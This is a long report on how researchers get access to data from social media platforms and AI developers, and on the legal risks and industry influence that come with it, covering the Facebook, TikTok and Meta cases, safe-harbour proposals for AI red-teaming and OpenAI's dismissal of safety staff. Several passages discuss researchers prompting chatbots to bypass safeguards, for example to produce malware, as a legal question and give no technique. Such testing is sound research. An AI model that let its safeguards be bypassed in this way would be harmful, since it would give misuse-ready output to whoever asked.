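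Facebook and Social Science One answered in a joint statement that more than 60 researchers at 30 universities already had data and could publish without anyone's approval. Facebook released another dataset in September, but the funders decided not to extend their support. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, announced that the original project would wind down by the end of the year.

In December the project's European advisers protested, and King and Persily signed with them. Social Science One's *Public statement European Advisory Committee* called the situation "untenable". The signatories thanked Facebook's data scientists and credited the company with being the first to try such a partnership. They wanted the full dataset and asked platforms to put in writing any legal barrier they claimed. They also asked public authorities to help arrange independent checks of the data, because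 every finding otherwise depended on trusting the company to have supplied complete and accurate records.

Researchers were right to worry about accuracy. Facebook released a fuller dataset in 2020, but in September 2021 it admitted that the American part left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. According to Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, researchers had been using the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had signed the 2019 protest, found the fault by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published, as Feinberg reported in the Independent.

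One re-analysis found that omitting those users had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against the suspicion that Facebook left them out to flatter itself. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated a study that the same team had published a few weeks before the admission. With the missing users restored, the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, and the study's main finding held. Other researchers told Murgia and colleagues that the error had made months of work unusable.

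Even an honest mistake of this size is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to cooperate. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, an early member of the project, told Murgia and colleagues that critics can always say the analysis may be wrong as long as nobody can verify the data. She added that platforms use this argument against researchers. A scholar who accepts a company's data may therefore have to defend a paper when the company questions the data.

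### The Ad Observatory: collecting data without permission

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University tried to avoid depending on Facebook's data. They built a browser plugin called Ad Observer, which sent them the political adverts that Facebook showed to volunteers who installed it. They published the results on a site called Ad Observatory.

Two weeks before the 2020 election, Facebook sent the NYU researchers a legal letter demanding that they stop using the plugin and take down their earlier results within 45 days. In August 2021, after months of negotiation, it closed their accounts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research* reports that this happened hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The researchers also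 lost access to Facebook's public archive of adverts and to CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project lost their access too.

Facebook's reason was privacy. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote that the plugin had collected the usernames and profile links of people who had never agreed to take part. McCoy replied that these "users" were advertisers, who had consented to making their adverts public. The two sides largely disagreed about whether a political advertiser has the same claim to privacy as an ordinary user, and for paid political messages McCoy's argument is stronger.

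Clark also cited the FTC settlement, as Facebook had done with Princeton. Two days later Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Facebook had by then acknowledged that the order did not require it to close the accounts. The company had given two research groups the same legal excuse within months and had to abandon it both times. Researchers who are told that a regulator requires a restriction would do well to check with the regulator.

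The New York team had also turned down an offer. Clark wrote that they could have used Facebook's official advertising data, which he called more comprehensive than theirs, "but they declined". Edelson had told Digiday in May that the official data left out too much detail about targeting. That data came from the same programme as the data the Princeton group had asked for. Two days after the closures, the Princeton group published its account to explain why it did not consider the alternative Facebook was offering a real one.

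### TikTok's terms and the ordinary work of publishing

When TikTok opened a research interface (API) in 2023, it asked researchers to send it their papers thirty days before publication. TikTok said it would check only for personal data that might need removing and would have no editorial privileges. Academics also objected to clauses unrelated to review. Joe Bak-Coleman, who later disputed the independence of AI evaluators, went through the terms step by step in *TikTok’s API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* (2023) and argued that a researcher could hardly publish anything without breaking them.

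TikTok's terms required researchers to refresh their data every fifteen days and delete anything that had disappeared from the platform. Videos do not disappear at random, so each deletion could change the results. Bak-Coleman's university required him to keep data for three years after a project, so accepting the terms would have forced him to break its rules. Researchers would also be unable to show deleted data to a journal that asked for it, or use it to answer an accusation of misconduct. The terms gave TikTok a permanent licence to use the research, although journals often demand exclusive rights. They also required researchers to let TikTok use their university's name in promotion, which most researchers have no authority to permit.

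In Bak-Coleman's most alarming scenario, TikTok responds to an unwelcome draft by deleting the underlying videos, so that the researcher has to delete the evidence. He gives no example of this happening, and he admits that researchers break such terms all the time. In *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API is Not TikTok*, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics agreed that the terms clashed with academic practice but did not think TikTok was unusual. YouTube, for example, had a similar rule with a thirty-day cycle.

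Terms like these can put researchers off even if the company never enforces them. The Star's *TikTok’s rules deter researchers from crunching data on users, misinformation* (2023) found academics at leading institutions hesitant to accept them, and one would speak only anonymously for fear of being blocked. Libby Hemphill, who directs a social media archive at the University of Michigan, was mostly worried about the advance copy. Other platforms had asked to review papers on privacy grounds and then tried to suppress bad news, though researchers had sometimes negotiated an end to this. More than 160 researchers had still applied. The same summer, X, formerly Twitter, sued a research organisation that had reported a rise in harmful content there.

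### The 2020 election studies: "independence by permission"

Meta's largest collaboration with academics avoided many of these problems. For the 2020 election, 17 outside academics worked with Meta's researchers on experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, they set the condition at the start that they would publish whatever they found without interference from Meta.

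The two sides divided the work as follows.

| Part of the work | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Controlled the research design and chose the methods | Could refuse on privacy or legal grounds, and ruled out inventing new features to test |
| Data | Checked the code and watched some analyses on a shared screen | Kept the raw data on individual users |
| Interpretation | Decided what the results meant and how to frame them | Could advise |
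| Money | Took no payment | Paid for the study |
| Publicity | Hired their own press team | Issued its own statements |

The project had further safeguards. The team registered its plans before running the experiments so that nobody could quietly change the question after seeing the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see findings until a few weeks before publication. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and interviewed 41 people.

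Wagner concluded in *Science*, in a piece published with the first papers in 2023, that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others. He said the academics had "independence by permission", and explained what he meant in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

One of Wagner's examples concerned data on who follows whom. The academics on one paper asked Meta for it, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, an academic remarked that the network data would have been nice to have. A Meta researcher replied that Meta could have provided some, because another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully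 but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

The order of the papers was another example. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. There were good scientific reasons for this order, because experiments are quicker to analyse and give better evidence of cause, but it also meant that the first headlines in July 2023 were favourable to Meta. A broader study of how political information moved through Facebook came later, and its lead author was a junior academic who needed it for a tenure case.

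Meta did not control the papers' conclusions but could describe them as it liked. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said the results added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and Science also disputed Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers appeared, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested.

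Academics on the project described it more favorably than the word "permission" might suggest. One told Murgia and colleagues in 2021 that the process was cumbersome but free of pressure. The academics' summary of the results was less favorable to Meta than Clegg's. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) called the algorithms "extremely influential" in what people saw, although changing them had not altered political attitudes. Some members still agreed with Wagner that Meta held the power. Tromble, who had also joined this project, said that only regulation would produce the transparency researchers wanted.

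#### A feed that changed during the experiment

Despite its safeguards, the project drew criticism in 2024. In one of its experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues had compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Users of the algorithmic feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content. But Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the break-glass changes could explain a considerable part of the published effect.

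Guess and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning in their paper that results might differ if Facebook ranked posts in another way. The random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the newest-first feed and the feed Facebook was running in those months. But it cannot show how the algorithm behaves in ordinary times, which is what most readers wanted to know. Subtracting one percentage from the other cannot show this either, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods do not match exactly.

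The criticism depended on data from Meta. Bagchi and colleagues used the Social Science One dataset under a sharing agreement, and Meta neither took part in their study nor reviewed it. Although the dataset had delays and faults, it let outsiders check a study that Meta had funded, which counts against the view that researchers should always refuse imperfect access. But Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so the next team may not be able to run a similar check.

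### A legal right instead of a favour

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. For public data, such as posts anyone can read, researchers apply directly to the platform. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. If the regulator finds they meet the law's conditions, it sends the platform a formal request on their behalf.

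Under the second route, the regulator rather than the platform decides on requests for data. The platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to persuade the regulator and propose another way to meet the request. The Act also requires vetted researchers to commit to publishing their results free of charge, so they don't have to bargain for permission to publish. Under these rules, Princeton could have asked someone other than Facebook what counted as confidential.

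The route to internal data opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but no researcher had obtained access. The Commission official who gave these figures said the process was improving, and the Commission had met the platforms the day before to help start the first requests. Applicants can also fail before a platform is involved. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, published an account of their own rejected request so that others could learn from it.

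Researchers have had more success with public data, but a court had to enforce their right to it. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, access to public posts without quotas until the end of June to study risks around the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act, partly over researchers' access. Researchers still have trouble getting data from other platforms. KInIT's *When Research APIs Close the Door* describes how a Slovak institute waited about a year and a half for TikTok's research interface, then got a more limited tool instead, with passwords that did not work at first.

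### What carries over to AI

The dispute over confidential information applies almost exactly to AI evaluation. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove a category of information at least as broad as the one Princeton refused to accept. Facebook's contract at least required the company to designate information as confidential and gave researchers the right to publish after thirty days. Transluce, however, may tell readers when redactions make a real difference, a right Princeton was not offered. An evaluator could still copy Princeton's approach by describing the finding they hope to publish and asking the company in writing, before signing, whether it would remove that finding.

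AI evaluators also depend on companies for complete records, and are probably less able to notice gaps. Giglietto found Facebook's error because he could compare the private figures with public ones. An evaluator can check claims about a released model by prompting it, but the logs of a training run or an internal monitoring system have no public counterpart. If the OpenAI employees approved to talk to Apollo Research behave like the Meta staff Wagner heard about in connection with the network data, Apollo will need to know exactly what to ask for.

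AI evaluators have one advantage over social media researchers because a saved version of a model stays the same. Facebook changed its feed in the middle of an experiment, whereas an AI developer can keep a checkpoint and let a second team repeat the test. However, a company can alter the filters and monitoring around the model during an assessment, so evaluators who study safeguards need a record of every change.

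Privacy matters less in most AI evaluations than it did in disputes over social media data. Platforms could object that millions of people had never agreed to take part in research, and the remedies were consent, anonymisation and secure storage. AI developers are mainly protecting commercial secrets and the security of their models, and anonymisation does not make a training method safe to show a competitor. Privacy matters just as much, however, when researchers ask to see customers' conversations with a chatbot.

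The Ad Observatory's method also has limited use. Volunteers could donate their chats with a released product, but the public has not used a developer's internal models, so researchers need the company's cooperation to study those.

A legal right of access would help, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers only large platforms and search engines. Even if legislators extended it to AI, its procedure would be too slow for assessments that last only weeks.

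## What legal risks come with testing, signing or refusing?

Researchers have no general legal right to examine a private AI model, so they need some form of permission from the company. Suppose a university researcher wants to test whether a chatbot will write malware if she prompts it to ignore its safeguards. She could use an ordinary account, but she would risk breaking the company's rules and perhaps American law, which governs most of the leading developers. She could instead ask the developer for an access agreement, which would permit the testing but give her duties to the company that may outlast the project.

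### Testing with an ordinary account

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its model, and the terms of service make any violation a breach of contract. The company can then close the account or sue. A researcher who tests safeguards can hardly avoid a violation, because she has to ask for something the policy forbids to show that a safeguard fails.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research by early 2024, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether any were fair.

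The paper describes one case, involving Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so his costs soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. Southen knows the facts first-hand, but he is also a party to the dispute.

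Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This could affect researchers, because proving that a model copies protected images requires making it produce some. Open models can come with similar conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

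Longpre and his co-authors compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later extended to some safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | Security research only | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | No | None found |
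| Meta | Security research only, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | No | None found |
| Cohere | Permission to stress-test the model, but no explicit legal promise | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

An appeals process evidently gave little protection by itself, since Midjourney had one. The promises about security research would not have helped the malware researcher much either, because they covered traditional flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger into somebody's account, but not harmful answers from a model.

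#### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue anyone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Many violations are also crimes. It is not obvious that talking a chatbot out of its safeguards violates the Act. The researcher has a valid account and uses the interface the company provides, which does not much resemble unauthorised entry. The company could answer that it authorised only the uses its policy allows. Longpre and his co-authors accept that the legal analysis is complicated. The researcher would probably be in a weaker position if she opened a new account after the company closed her first, because closing it would have expressly withdrawn the company's permission.

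Companies have used the Act against security researchers. The closest example in AI comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the safe harbour proposal, notes that OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large commercial opponent, not attacking an academic, but its argument shows that a developer was willing to describe the testing of its model as hacking when it had enough at stake.

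The criminal risk is smaller. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not bind companies, and it defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". That definition might cover testing whether a chatbot writes malware on request, but probably not whether it gives worse career advice to women. Some tests are risky whatever the researcher's motive, because some jurisdictions make it a crime to knowingly generate certain images, and a company's promise not to sue does not prevent prosecution.

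#### The ban on bypassing copyright locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. AI researchers worry that a company could claim that a model's safeguards are such a measure. A company can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for commercial or financial gain can be a crime, though academic testing would rarely meet that condition.

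Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers had already won one. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that in the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for another to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, including outputs that are biased, sexually explicit or infringing. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it, finding that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account because it dislikes a test.

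Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the denial of the exemption was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian agreed with Perlmutter that AI research needed wider attention from Congress and regulators. The final rule, the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), calls section 1201 "ill-suited" to settling basic policy questions about new technology.

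Researchers did not get the exemption, but Perlmutter's reasoning may help them. If a developer sued under section 1201, the researcher's lawyer could point out that she attributed the problem to something other than that section. That would not settle the case, because she never ruled that bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is lawful. The exemptions granted in 2024 last three years, so petitioners can try again in the next round. They will have to show that section 1201 is more likely than not to hamper lawful research. Their best evidence would be a company's threat against someone under that section.

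### The safe harbour proposal and what came of it

Longpre and his co-authors proposed in March 2024 that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under the copyright law, and waive any of its terms that forbade the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was in good faith.

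The other commitment concerned accounts, since a company that promises not to sue can still lock a researcher out. The company would offer independent review of applications for access, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually ninety days.

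The value of a promise to protect good-faith research depends a lot on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their existing policies. That weakens the protection when a researcher needs it most, because the company would be judging her motives just after she had embarrassed it. Longpre's group wanted the protection to depend on her conduct, which she could defend in court if necessary.

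Companies also reasonably worry that anyone they catch extracting malware from a chatbot can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities, nonprofits or a national research programme could vouch for people and take responsibility for any misuse. This would suit a researcher with a university post, but an artist working alone, like Southen, would first have to find an institution willing to do this for him.

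More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still unclear.

Stanford HAI's February 2025 brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* stated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Some of the people behind a 2024 review of seven companies wrote the brief and relied on that review, so it is not much evidence of what had changed since.

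In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, made a broader attempt by announcing a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it is meant to cover AI safety and other unintended behaviour as well as security, which would close the gap that left the malware researcher exposed. It helps her only if the developer whose system she is testing has adopted it.

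Even then, the two sides may disagree about good faith. For ordinary security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance tells both sides to look to common best practice, which is fairer than leaving the decision to the company. This may work less well in AI, where researchers have not yet agreed on what good practice is. They differ, for example, on whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to print the prompts that worked.

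Policymakers have mostly offered encouragement. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the proposal to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that safe harbours for outside evaluators could increase transparency. This support was not fully independent, because Bommasani and one of his senior advisers, Percy Liang, had also worked on the original proposal. The report took no position on any particular bill. In its open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum was still asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

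### Testing under an agreement

An access agreement removes much of this uncertainty, because a company can hardly call a test hacking if it has agreed to the test in writing. But the agreement protects the researcher only for the work it covers. If she opens logs that the contract does not mention, she may breach it and again risk liability under the anti-hacking law.

Confidentiality is probably her largest new risk. If the developer believes she has published a secret, it can sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. Being careful reduces this risk only if she knows in advance what is secret, and Facebook's data contract did not guarantee that. If her duty of confidentiality outlasts the contract, as Facebook's did, and she later tests a rival's model, she will have to remember which of her ideas came from confidential documents.

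University lawyers will also look for an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Facebook's contract gave researchers a limited one, but an AI developer might instead want the evaluator's employer to pay if the evaluator leaks a model. The loss could be far more than a small nonprofit could pay, and the nonprofit might reasonably refuse for that reason alone, even if it were completely free to publish. Working on the developer's devices, as Transluce does at OpenAI, makes such a leak less likely to be the evaluator's fault. Evaluators may therefore accept less control over their notes in return for less liability.

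#### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement clause forbids a person from criticising a company, sometimes even when the criticism is true and based on public information. OpenAI used to include one in the agreement it asked departing employees to sign. The agreement was confidential, and for people who joined after 2019 it came with a threat to their shares in the company. After the practice became public in 2024, OpenAI told many former employees that it was releasing them from the clause or did not intend to enforce it.

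Some of those employees had gone on to test models or work on AI policy, so when an evaluator did not criticize OpenAI, readers could not tell whether the evaluator had no criticism or had signed away the right to voice it. One former employee hesitated even to announce having been released, because the duty to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply.

The clause may have had less effect than critics feared. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR had signed it, and later said the financial threat had never influenced any decision. This person had sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and had since received legal advice that a court would probably not enforce the agreement. But they thought having signed did make some difference, because evaluators want companies to trust them to keep their word. They considered ordinary confidentiality and the informal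 ways a company can make life difficult, such as losing interest in joint research, bigger obstacles to criticism.

That is one person's recollection, but an evaluator who hopes for more access has a reason to comply even with a clause that no court would enforce.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator's contacts inside a company can also lose their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was METR's contact at the company, and both he and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

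OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not say what they were (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

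The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, denied leaking anything to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
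- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

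Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has withheld the details needed to check its account, possibly for legal or personal reasons. The researchers are more specific, and they concede that Wang opened the email and that Balesni shared material outside the company. They dispute that any of this broke the rules in force at the time.

Forlini reports that Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Wang's own case is not good evidence for this, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with an outside group. Korbak's case is much better evidence, if his account of the meeting is accurate.

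The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. The work with METR did not end, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and Apollo Research the following month. The researchers had asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's agreement does that, but it lets Apollo talk only to employees OpenAI has approved.

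OpenAI took no known legal action against METR over these contacts. The damage to an evaluator is indirect, because employees who fear for their jobs will be less willing to explain what the documents leave out.

### Lawsuits against critics

The best-known recent suit against a research organisation is the one X filed in July 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit. CCDH had used automated tools to collect posts from X and reported that the platform allowed hate speech and disinformation to spread. X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Its claims included breach of contract and a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, both of which a researcher testing a chatbot might also face.

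A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, the appeal judges seemed unconvinced by its arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages under the contract, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Despite the dismissal, CCDH was still defending itself more than three years after X sued.

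The question about damages matters most for AI testing. A researcher who bypasses a chatbot's safeguards may well have broken her contract, but the company must also show what it lost. Usually its main loss would be damage to its reputation from unfavorable findings. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute and several civil-liberties groups argued that a company should not be able to recover such losses through a contract claim. If the appeal court accepts this argument, AI developers in California would have little to gain from suing over a critical report.

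The comparison isn't exact, because CCDH was studying a platform where most posts are public. A chatbot's answers are private and available only through an account, so a developer could more plausibly argue that the researcher obtained something it had never agreed to show her.

An evaluator that won in an American court might still face suits abroad, and legal costs could bankrupt a small one long before it won. X has also sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, in Ireland and Singapore. In December 2025 an American appeals court overturned an order that had blocked those suits, because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. The group said it had already spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

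### How worried should a researcher be?

Someone who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account risks losing the account but is unlikely to be sued. No AI developer appears to have sued an academic for good-faith testing of its model. Longpre and his co-authors took most of their examples of legal action from older disputes over computer security and social media. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They cited dozens of published studies of ways to defeat models' safeguards, so fear of the law has not stopped this research.

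Legal risk may have changed what people study. In informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, researchers described waiting for others to go first and then copying their methods. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Others had an incentive to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images. The authors admit that the sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone the risk had deterred altogether. The people they talked to also had an interest in stronger protection, which could have led them to overstate the effect.

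The legal risk is greater for an organisation whose reports cost a company money. X accused CCDH of driving away advertisers, and OpenAI made its hacking allegation against a newspaper that was suing it. A professor who finds a flaw and reports it privately gives a developer much less reason to sue, and can usually call on a university's lawyers. A small nonprofit that campaigns against a company's products has neither advantage, so it can reasonably be more cautious even if the law is on its side.

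Turning down an access agreement carries little legal risk of its own. A researcher who has signed nothing has no contractual duty of secrecy to the developer and can still criticise it using public information. The exception is when the company makes her sign a non-disclosure agreement before showing her the terms. That agreement may prevent her from explaining why she refused, so she should settle whether she can do so before signing it.

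## Does depending on a company change what researchers report?

Researchers who need something from a company, such as money, a job, information or another invitation, may write a gentler report than the evidence supports, and may not notice they are doing so. This can happen even when they follow every term of the access agreement and the company redacts nothing.

Scholars of government have studied this problem in regulators. They call it regulatory capture when a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, for instance by keeping competitors out. Critics can apply the term "capture" to almost any decision a company likes, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later proposed a stricter test. They said anyone alleging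 capture should show what the public interest required, that regulation repeatedly moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and helped bring it about.

AI evaluators can't write rules or stop a release, so a company would gain nothing by capturing them in Stigler's sense, though it could gain a lot from a favourable report. The stricter test still applies with little change. A critic would need to show that evaluators' findings had moved away from the evidence and that the company had helped cause the shift.

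### How a company can influence research it doesn't control

Credit ratings are the standard example of influence through payment. A company that issues a bond pays an agency to grade it, and can go to another agency if it expects a better grade there. The agency therefore has reason to worry about losing customers, even if nobody bribes it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed.

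Money can also distort research without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes and then leaves them alone. In its example, drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat an irregular heartbeat, were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of the funding, and all of them could have been honest. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators could get the same result by picking a sincere group whose tests rarely find problems.

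An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who has just left a developer may still have friends or shares there. But many people learn how to train and monitor AI models at AI companies, so an evaluation organization that never hired from them would know less about what to look for.

A researcher who depends on a company for information may produce sound work that misses the most important harm. In one current project, Meta is giving four selected laboratories data about teenage users, but the researchers are not allowed to ask what content those teenagers saw. Meta's earlier research had found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the four laboratories cannot discover anything of that kind. If Apollo's head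 of research is right that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training, Apollo has a similar problem.

The choice of statistical standard can also affect what researchers report. Meta's researchers once counted evidence of a benefit to users' well-being if the p-value was below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in ten. The 2020 election studies, on which Meta worked with outside academics, corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, which made any single result harder to establish. In one of them, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the study did not count the effect as significant. It would have counted under the standard Meta had used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and it is the looser standard that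 needs justifying, but someone who read only one of the papers would not have noticed the difference.

Researchers may also come to share the industry's views because they have the same training, friends and donors. Bak-Coleman charted these connections for the AI Evaluator Forum's members in November 2026. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, many of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. The charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the same network.

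This shows that they move in the same circles, but it is weaker evidence that they are lenient. Many people in those circles believe AI could kill everyone, which is not a view a company would normally pay to promote. Their shared outlook is more likely to affect which dangers get attention. OpenAI's four pilots all concern misaligned behaviour, the tests for it or the inner workings of models, and none is about discrimination or working conditions. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses warnings that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", would presumably want evaluators to study different things even if those evaluators had no ties to the industry.

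### Hoping to be invited back

An evaluator who takes no money from a company and wants no job there may still hope to assess its next model. That hope could affect the evaluator's report even if the company offers no bribe and makes no threat.

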